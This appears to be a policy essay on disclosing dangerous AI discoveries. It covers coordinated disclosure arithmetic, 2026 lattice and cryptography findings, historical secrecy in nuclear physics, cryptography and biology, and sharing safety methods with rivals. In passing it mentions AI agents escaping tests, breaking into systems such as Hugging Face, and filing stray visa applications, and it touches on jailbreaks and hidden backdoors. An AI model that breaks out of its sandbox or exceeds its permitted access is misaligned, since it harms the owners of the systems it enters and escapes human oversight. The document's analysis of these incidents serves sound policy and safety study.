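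Their examples were mostly fake text and voices. AI agents now break into computers, so some dangerous AI knowledge is about software, and the usual norms for disclosing software flaws fit it better. A jailbreak of a model that runs on its developer's own servers also resembles a software flaw, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user. But if the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, a fix may never reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

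### How waiting changes exposure

Suppose a company needs two months to write a fix for a flaw, and each customer needs another month to install it. If the finder publishes the flaw immediately, attackers can use it for three months. If the finder waits until the fix is ready, attackers normally learn of the flaw then and have one month to use it. But they might discover it themselves halfway through the delay, which would give them two months.

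| Policy | Attackers don't find the flaw | Attackers find it after one month | Average if the chance of discovery is 10% | Average if the chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Wait two months | 1 month | 2 months | 1.1 months | 1.8 months |

If attackers have a probability p of finding the flaw, waiting exposes each system for an average of 1 + p months. In this example, waiting is better even if they are certain to find it, but its advantage shrinks as p rises.

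The example leaves out what defenders can do before they have a fix. If customers could switch off the faulty feature within 0.5 months of hearing about it, immediate publication would expose them for no longer than that. Waiting would expose them for 0.6 months on average if the chance of discovery was 10%, and for 1.3 months if it was 80%. However, some customers need the feature and can't switch it off.

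The example also assumes that secrecy doesn't slow the company down. A company might take six months to write the fix in private but only two under public pressure. If attackers again had an 80% chance of finding the flaw midway, waiting would expose each system for 3.4 months on average, longer than publishing at once would. It also treats every month of exposure as equally harmful, although a flaw that one spy agency knows about may do less damage than one that every criminal can use.

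### Coordinated disclosure under strain

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. The finder first tells whoever can fix the weakness, and the two agree on a date for telling the public. This deadline gives the recipient time to develop a fix and a reason to finish it.

Anthropic followed this approach in the summer of 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the July announcement with them, and the scheme was publicly withdrawn 17 hours after the announcement. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review but was not yet part of any standard, so its designers could abandon it without asking millions of people to install anything.

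Owners of software that people already use have a harder job, and AI is giving them much more work. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the figure for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

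Fixes have not kept up with the flaws AI finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. The ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so by that count maintainers had fixed about 4%. Some reports were probably recent, and a ledger can lag behind repairs, so the true share may be higher.

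AI therefore favours publishing sooner, because attackers with similar models are more likely to find a flaw themselves, but also waiting longer, because overloaded maintainers take longer to write fixes. If a backlog stretched the writing time in the example from two months to six, even under public pressure, and attackers had an 80% chance of finding the flaw midway, then waiting would expose each system for 3.4 months and publishing at once would expose it for seven. Waiting would still be better, but the exposure would be nearly twice the 1.8 months it was before the backlog. A company whose AI finds thousands of flaws could probably do more good by helping to write the fixes than by adjusting its publication dates.

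### Anthropic's lattice cryptography results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a collection of papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of finding certain points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting it because a large quantum computer, which would solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers, could break the encryption now in wide use. The replacements are called post-quantum cryptography. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards, use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make them efficient but may also give attackers more to exploit.

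Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that exploits those patterns. It runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had believed. That does not make the algorithm fast on problems of the size people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes n^(16 log₂ n). At n = 256, the older attack needs 2^128 steps and the new one needs 2^1024. At n = 8,192, the new attack is faster, needing 2^2704 steps compared with 2^4096 for the older one.

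The real standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more components of that size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside experts, concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the new attack to break them. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

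NIST (2026) likewise assessed the research and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) explained that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

Anthropic told the US government about the results in advance and gave them to several of the panel's members on 16 November, two weeks before publication, so the panel could publish its assessment on the same day as the papers. Without that assessment, a frightened reader might have postponed the move to post-quantum systems. The panel advised everyone to continue the move, because breaking the older systems would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires.

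Shevlane and Dafoe's framework clearly favours publication here. Nobody can currently use the attack, while defenders can choose stronger settings or develop alternatives before they finish installing the new standards. Publication carried some risk, because the panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and a foreign intelligence agency can build on it as easily as a university can. But openness also lets defenders watch the improvements and react.

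The panel also asked AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Researchers rarely get much credit for failed attacks, but a record of them would help designers decide which systems to trust, while attackers would learn mainly where not to spend their time.

### The discoveries that officials kept secret

Two days later, US agencies announced different discoveries and withheld the details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quoted their statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told owners of the most sensitive government networks to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography. It listed several methods to remove but did not say that anyone had broken them.

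Many people confused this warning with the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the new discovery from the US through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

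| Question | Lattice results, published | Weaknesses in current systems, withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find them anyway? | Possibly | Plausibly, since two companies separately found weaknesses |
| Can attackers use them? | No, the attack is far too slow | Perhaps some governments; Whitehouse does not expect criminals to |
| Is there a fix? | Standards need none yet | Yes, post-quantum cryptography |
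| How fast can the fix spread? | Designers can still change their plans | Years for many organisations |

The last row gives the best reason for treating the two cases differently. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years early, but US agencies have until 2035 to finish. Attackers could use a published method for most of that time. But the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and no repair can protect a message after it has been copied. Owners therefore needed an early warning even though they did not need the method.

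On the day the NSA published its warning, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared its recommendations with the agency's earlier ones. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used group of cryptographic methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. A foreign intelligence agency could have made the same inference from the warning.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticised the officials for leaving the public to rely on such guesses. He wrote that people were panicking, and that a rushed upgrade can cost more than a planned one and take important systems offline. NIST's statement named no affected methods either, and seemed to him to cover only the published lattice work. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reported that bitcoin fell dramatically after the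 announcement.

Withholding the methods seems right while so many systems remain unprotected. The case for withholding the names of the affected systems is weaker, and it weakened further once Valsorda published his inference. Attackers might still learn from official confirmation that the search was worth the effort. But hospitals and banks would also learn which systems to replace first, and most of them have nobody on staff who can work this out from an NSA advisory.

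### Dividing an incident report

The same reasoning applies to reports of AI incidents, although many contain little that an attacker could use. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that for accidents, careless users take the place of attackers. A careless developer does not want its agent to submit visa applications to a real government website, so an account of how this happened at Anthropic can only help the developer avoid the same mistake. The account would not help somebody who wanted to file false applications, because they would already know how.

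Reports of break-ins need more care because someone may want to repeat the attack. Even so, these reports usually contain some information that can safely be made public and some that should go only to people who can fix the problem.

| Subject | Public | Restricted to those who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The event | That it happened, when, and when the company noticed | Full logs |
| Harm | Who or what the system affected, and how badly | Passwords, private data and addresses of vulnerable systems |
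| Cause | A general explanation, such as poor monitoring or unintended internet access | The exact steps and any unrepaired flaw |
| Remedy | What the company changed and what users should do | Details of defences that would help someone evade them |

Who should receive the restricted information depends on the flaw. A vendor needs the details of a flaw in its product, and other AI developers need enough to check their own test environments. A government investigator should see everything. Once the fix is widely installed, most of the restricted information can become public so that outside researchers can check the company's explanation.

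Part of a report may need to be public immediately. Hugging Face's first notice in July 2026 had to reach all its customers because only they could replace their access tokens. A warning to a single software vendor, like the one OpenAI gave that month, can stay private. Neither company had to publish a working method of attack to give its warning.

Victims may have their own reasons for wanting anonymity, as some did in Anthropic's October report. A short delay in naming a victim is fair while its systems are still vulnerable. Once they are fixed, the main reason to withhold the name is to spare the victim embarrassment, which a regulator should weigh separately from security.

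### When "dual-use" becomes an excuse

A company could use the restricted column to hide its mistakes by describing an entire report as dual-use. Outsiders would struggle to object without seeing what it had withheld.

The facts that embarrass a company usually don't help attackers. The missed warnings were probably among the most embarrassing details in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, but they would not help anyone break into a computer. The State Department official who revealed the number of Anthropic's stray visa applications also did no obvious harm to security.

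Sometimes disclosing a fact would both embarrass a company and help attackers, for example if the company has failed to repair a basic flaw. A regulator could then let the company withhold the fact if it stated publicly what kind of detail it had left out, explained to an independent reviewer who could misuse that detail and how, and accepted a date by which it must publish or justify a further delay. A company that had only its reputation to protect would find it hard to give the reviewer that explanation.

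The reviewer must also have no stake in keeping a weakness secret. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, so it can have reasons to want a weakness to stay unknown. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses the AI companies found, and concedes that only people with access to classified information could answer. According to the Reuters story, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, and the agency is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding.

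Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian would rather have NIST speak for the government, with independent cryptographers briefed and free to talk. Under his proposal, more people could leak a method, but someone other than a code-breaking agency could also judge whether the secrecy still protects the public.

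## Attempts to restrict publication in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology

The NSA's request that AI companies pause their research on code-breaking resembles several attempts that governments and scientists have made since 1939 to restrict work on nuclear fission, cryptography and dangerous viruses. Some of these attempts relied on law and others on goodwill, and they lasted from a few weeks to several decades.

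### Nuclear physics

In early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that it might make an atomic bomb possible. He asked colleagues in the United States and France to stop publishing research on fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the Americans then saw little point in withholding their own results.

A second attempt, begun in the summer of 1940, worked better. American journals sent papers on fission to a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit, which could ask authors to delay publication. No law required anyone to comply, but it helped that few laboratories did this research, that many of the physicists had fled fascism, and that journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors kept the credit for their discoveries. Fission research stayed out of the journals until the end of the war.

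Withholding American papers on fission may have slowed the German bomb project, whose physicists rejected graphite as a reactor material because of a faulty measurement that the unpublished work would have corrected. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American fission papers had stopped appearing, concluded that the US was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Hatz describes two later assessments of this period. Katja Grace judged that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success, though it probably encouraged later censorship and made physicists think harder about how others might use their work. Toby Ord emphasised that Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime bomb project despite its tight security. He inferred that an AI developer with equally good security would still leak its main ideas, and that it could not leave safety work until the end because its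 rivals would be close behind.

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary silence with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the government released it. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains the unusual theory the government later built on this definition, that such information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if no official ever classified it and the writer got none of it from the government.

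The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb by 1952, and it kept American companies out of nuclear power. It also came too late to stop the Soviet Union, whose spies helped it build the bomb it tested in 1949.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology, a programme later known as Atoms for Peace. The following year Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that companies could build reactors and the government could share reactor knowledge abroad. In 1955 scientists from more than 70 countries met in Geneva to exchange reactor knowledge, though weapon designs stayed secret. The release helped many countries generate nuclear power, but the same knowledge could also help them make weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful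 purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

In March 1979 the U.S. government tried to use the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Robert Warren found that some of it was not and blocked publication. He believed this was the first time an American court had stopped a publication in this way.

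Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that also takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and work faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping it would violate an important freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) describes a similar asymmetry in AI research, where publication is also irreversible. But Warren's argument favours censorship whenever a government can describe a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely.

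The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, other newspapers published the information, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court decided whether the government can censor an idea that a private citizen worked out without access to secret documents.

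The restricted data rules remain in force, but AI has no equivalent. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the most important difference in this case was that a specific law applied. Without such a law, the US government would probably find it hard to stop an AI company from publishing a dangerous result from research it had funded itself.

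### Cryptography

In one report, the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined restricted data and two newer disputes, over secret patents and academic cryptography. Until the 1970s the NSA had faced little domestic competition in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without secret material.

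In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers. He gave only his home address and warned that publishing cryptography research could violate arms export laws. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman that he could legally publish, but that if a court found him guilty, he would have to pay any fine and serve any jail term himself. Two of Hellman's students let him present their work at a conference that October because the university could more easily defend a professor. The government took no action.

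The government did act against some inventors. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts the case of George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who applied for a patent on an encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. After protests, the government withdrew it that June, and in October it withdrew a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler.

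Inman then sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one, which left a voluntary arrangement. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group made up of academics and the NSA's general counsel. The group recommended that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could suggest changes or a delay, giving its reasons where possible. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, and they could ignore the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

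By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The review scheme lasted about a decade. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Inman said it fell apart because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law article that called for legislation, judged the scheme a failure. The scheme burdened researchers so little that this verdict seems harsh, but nobody can say how much it protected, because authors were free not to submit dangerous papers. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

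The NSA had more influence over funding and standards. It reviewed grant proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. The NSA had approved a grant that supported the work leading to RSA, a widely used public-key system, because the proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat. In 1980 the agency objected to new proposals by two of RSA's inventors, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. The NSF eventually funded both, but Rivest got his grant more than a year after the objection, once his university had negotiated over a clause on reporting results that might need classification.

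The standards caused more lasting damage. When IBM designed a national encryption standard in the 1970s, the NSA tried to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker had only 1/256 as many keys to try as with 64 bits. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

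Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs decades later that the harm from open research had been smaller than he feared. The new methods spread more slowly than he had expected, with little demand outside governments, so foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had projected. He also said that he would now care more about how quickly the new systems could protect private information, and he gave the theft of F-35 fighter design data as an example of the harm weak security can do. Hellman regretted following his ego at the time instead of trying to understand both sides.

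The closest comparison is Britain, where mathematicians at GCHQ, its counterpart to the NSA, had also discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s but kept them secret until 1997. The published American versions became the basis of online banking and shopping, to which GCHQ's discovery contributed nothing. People trusted the published methods because outsiders had been able to spend decades trying to break them. The lattice cryptography results of 2026 came out of the same tradition.

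### How unrestricted research became US policy

By 1982 the dispute had spread beyond cryptography. US officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American university research to improve its weapons, and the Defense Department and NSF sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The study panel, chaired by former Cornell president Dale Corson, found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

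The Corson panel recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology met four conditions. It had to be developing quickly, with a short path from basic science to use. It had to have direct military applications, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Transferring it had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. The United States had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls.

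Some frontier AI research would probably meet the first three conditions, with China in place of the Soviet Union. The fourth is harder to meet because Chinese developers also know much of what American developers know, though a new training method known to only one American company might meet it for a few months.

Three years later, President Reagan turned the panel's general conclusion into policy with National Security Decision Directive 189, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive is the closest US precedent for making openness a national goal. Its main provision is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted".

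The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires control of the results, the funding agency must classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. The government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work that it funds, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

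Those last words create a large exception, because Congress can add restrictions at any time and the arms export laws already contained some. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and the memorandum circulated with it left the administration a loophole. Export rules on technical data continued to cause conflict. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted that officials had applied them even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend.

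The directive applies to federally funded work at universities and laboratories and excludes proprietary research, so it does not cover most of what OpenAI or Anthropic does. It stops the government from restricting what researchers publish but does not require anyone to publish. Because it is a presidential directive rather than a law, a president can withdraw it.

No later president has rescinded National Security Decision Directive 189, the 1985 policy on publishing federally funded fundamental research. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official, reaffirmed it in a memo that called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" of control, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2026 Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* described the directive as still current but under pressure. US export rules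 on dual-use technology follow its approach, exempting research that scientists intend to publish unless the scientists have agreed to keep it secret for security or commercial reasons.

The pressure mostly concerns whom researchers work with, not what they publish. The AAU, an association of research universities, describes recent defence laws that bar the Defense Department from funding universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that NSF plans to stop grantees from spending its money on work with organisations on restricted lists. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported in December that NSF had softened its proposals, but that research groups still expected them to discourage collaborations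 that benefit the United States.

Presidents have also set other aims alongside openness. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) makes leadership in science a security objective and protection from foreign theft one of four pillars, while warning that protection should not unduly slow innovation. After 41 years, the wording of Directive 189 is unchanged, and researchers may publish almost as freely as before but have much less freedom to choose co-authors. The directive's phrase "to the maximum extent possible" made openness the default for agencies but left later governments wide discretion to decide what was possible.

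### Biology

Biologists first restricted experiments rather than papers. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding.

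As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. They lost some months of work, and NIH later relaxed the rules as the feared accidents did not happen. But the scientists at Asilomar mainly considered accidents and set aside deliberate misuse, which was central to the next big dispute.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers about H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. The teams had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. That December a board of biosecurity experts that advises the US government urged the journals, which were free to refuse, to publish the conclusions but leave out the details.

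Redaction turned out to be impractical. Health officials who monitored outbreaks wanted the details so they could recognise dangerous changes in the virus, and nobody had a system for giving the details to everyone with a good reason to see them and no one else. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. If the details had been withheld, the research could also have lost its exemption from export controls, which depends on the intention to publish.

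In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and supported Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing, which he did under protest. Both papers had appeared by the end of June, several months late because of the dispute. Flu researchers also began a voluntary pause in such experiments in January 2012, which lasted about a year.

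Splitting an AI incident report into public and restricted parts requires deciding in advance who may see the restricted part and how they will get it. A government that waits for a dangerous report before working this out may find, as the board did when redaction failed, that its only real choices are to publish everything or nothing.

US policy has since focused on which experiments to fund. A new review system was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

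The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that is meant to produce, or risks producing, any of seven dangerous outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, if the research could seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. Researchers who discover that their work may have fallen under it must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to report can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

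The policy makes very few demands on publishers, saying that journals "could consider" a stricter review of risky papers. It exempts most purely computational research unless foreign entities of concern take part, but it covers plans to produce computer-generated designs in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology. Officials admit that they would need a new law to stop dangerous research that receives no federal money.

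Critics think the policy covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that vague wording would complicate the rules. One of those supporters, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) from the Chinese site 虎嗅网. The same article reported that agencies had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

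### Which of these cases AI resembles

The table compares the three fields, at the time of their main disputes, with frontier AI.

| Field | Who had the knowledge | Rare materials needed | Defence against misuse | Who controlled the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1940s | A few laboratories, then a large secret project | Yes, weapons-grade uranium or plutonium | Almost none | Mostly governments |
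| Cryptography, 1970s | A few dozen researchers outside government | No | Stronger encryption | Universities, often with public money |
| H5N1 influenza, 2011 | A few specialist teams, and many others who could follow them | Virus samples and secure laboratories | Partial: vaccines, drugs and monitoring | Universities, mostly with public money |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Several companies, with others months behind | Many advanced chips to train a model, far fewer to run one | Good for some software flaws, poor for other misuse | Private companies |

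The scarcity of materials probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons more than secrecy did. By 1979 many countries had capable physicists, but only five had a hydrogen bomb. Cryptography needed no special materials, so once the ideas were public, anyone with a computer could use them, and the NSA's restrictions failed.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology while a company is training a model, because few organisations can afford enough chips. It becomes more like cryptography once somebody publishes the weights, because people can copy them for almost nothing. A restriction therefore has a reasonable chance of working before release, at least until rivals catch up, but very little chance afterwards.

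AI research is under private control, which makes it more like cryptography than like nuclear weapons research. The government could classify the work of the wartime nuclear laboratories because it paid for them, and it can restrict biology research through grants. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so the US government has mostly had to ask for their cooperation. The physicists of 1940 showed that voluntary restraint can work when the group is small and its members share a fear. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI developers keep sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which would protect a researcher's claim to a discovery much as the dates recorded by journals did for those physicists.

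A modern version of the NSA's review scheme would have far more papers to review. Wallerstein thought the scheme suited cryptography because the field was tiny, with fewer than 100 papers a year, and a government agency understood them. He doubted that other fields met these conditions. The NSA reviewed about 46 papers in the scheme's early years, while OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in a single day. In 2026, the NSA was considering getting a first look at AI discoveries. If it does, it will probably need AI to do much of the reading.

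Hellman, Morland and Fouchier wanted to publish, and governments tried to stop or delay them. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are already free to publish most of their research but often choose not to for commercial reasons. A promise like Directive 189, which protected scientists from official secrecy, would therefore not get AI companies' safety findings published.

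## Sharing safety information with rival states

A government that learns about a safety failure has to decide which other governments to tell. Telling a rival is harder than telling an ally. For the United States, the main rival is China, which competes with it in AI. An accident that begins in China could also harm Americans.

### When a rival's safety helps at home

An AI agent that escaped from a test in Shanghai could break into a Chicago hospital's computer systems. Americans also use Chinese open-weight models, so they would benefit if Chinese developers learned to make those models safer.

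One country could also mistake the other's accident for an attack. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until nine days after the intrusion began. If the agents had come from a Chinese company and the victim had been an American power grid, US officials might have spent those nine days deciding how to retaliate. A short warning that an agent had escaped, and from where, could prevent that without revealing how the model works. The nuclear convention adopted after Chernobyl requires a similar warning.

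Sharing a safety method is riskier than sending a warning, because the rival may respond by using AI more. Suppose a rival runs 100 hazardous AI systems a year, each with a 2% chance of an accident that harms the other country, so that country can expect two accidents a year. If it shares a method that halves the risk per system, and the rival responds by running more than 200 systems, it can expect more than two accidents a year.

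| Systems the rival runs after learning the method | Chance of an accident per system | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 150 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 |

Sharing a safety method with a rival reduces accidents only if the risk per system falls by a larger factor than the number of systems grows. Suppose it does, and that each accident does the country 10 units of harm. If sharing cuts the expected number of accidents from 2 to 1.5, it prevents 5 units of harm. The country should still keep the method to itself if the rival's faster progress, or the secrets that sharing would reveal, would do it more than 5 units of harm. Nobody can measure those two harms well, and much of the disagreement about sharing is about how large they are.

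### What the United States shared about nuclear weapons

The United States had to choose whether to share nuclear weapons safety information with its rivals. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how countries transfer nuclear safety and security technology, including to their rivals. One such technology is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

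In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, draw on Ding's study to explain why. Both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

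Three decades later, the United States refused to share the locks with China, and after 2001 it refused Pakistan as well. By then the locks were built into the warheads, so explaining how a lock worked could reveal how the warhead worked. In 2007 Sanger and Broad reported in the New York Times that some officials feared Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons, and that the same fear had ruled out sharing with China. Pakistan worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. The United States instead gave Pakistan less revealing help, such as detection equipment.

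Cooperation with Russia went much further in the 1990s. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and they later worked together at Russian sites to guard and track nuclear material.

Ding concludes that how a country can share safety technology with a rival depends heavily on the technology's complexity. A country can share a simple safety device by explaining the idea and letting the rival build its own version. Sharing a complex one takes long, practical help from people who have worked on it, and the trust this requires can grow through years of contact between scientists.

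Complexity is probably only part of the explanation. Russia in the 1990s was also short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, which made everything easier to share. But Ding's argument is still a useful way to sort AI safety knowledge. One lesson of 2026 was that a hacking test should not have open access to the internet, and a developer can pass that on in a sentence. A method of training models not to pursue a task regardless of the consequences is more like the later locks, because explaining it properly could reveal how the company trains its models.

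AI safety methods can also make a rival's AI more useful, as training from human feedback did for language models. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, although it might make a government more willing to move its weapons around.

### Which AI safety research rivals could do together

Bucknall and colleagues judge possible joint research by four risks. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up with the leader, or expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the defences of a country's power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two countries build together.

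They apply these tests to four areas. "Verification" means ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. "Protocols" are agreed procedures and standards. "Infrastructure" includes shared software and computers, and "evaluations" measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
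|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if the methods only confirm known facts | Possible, since inspectors may see hardware and security systems | Possible through backdoors that hide cheating |
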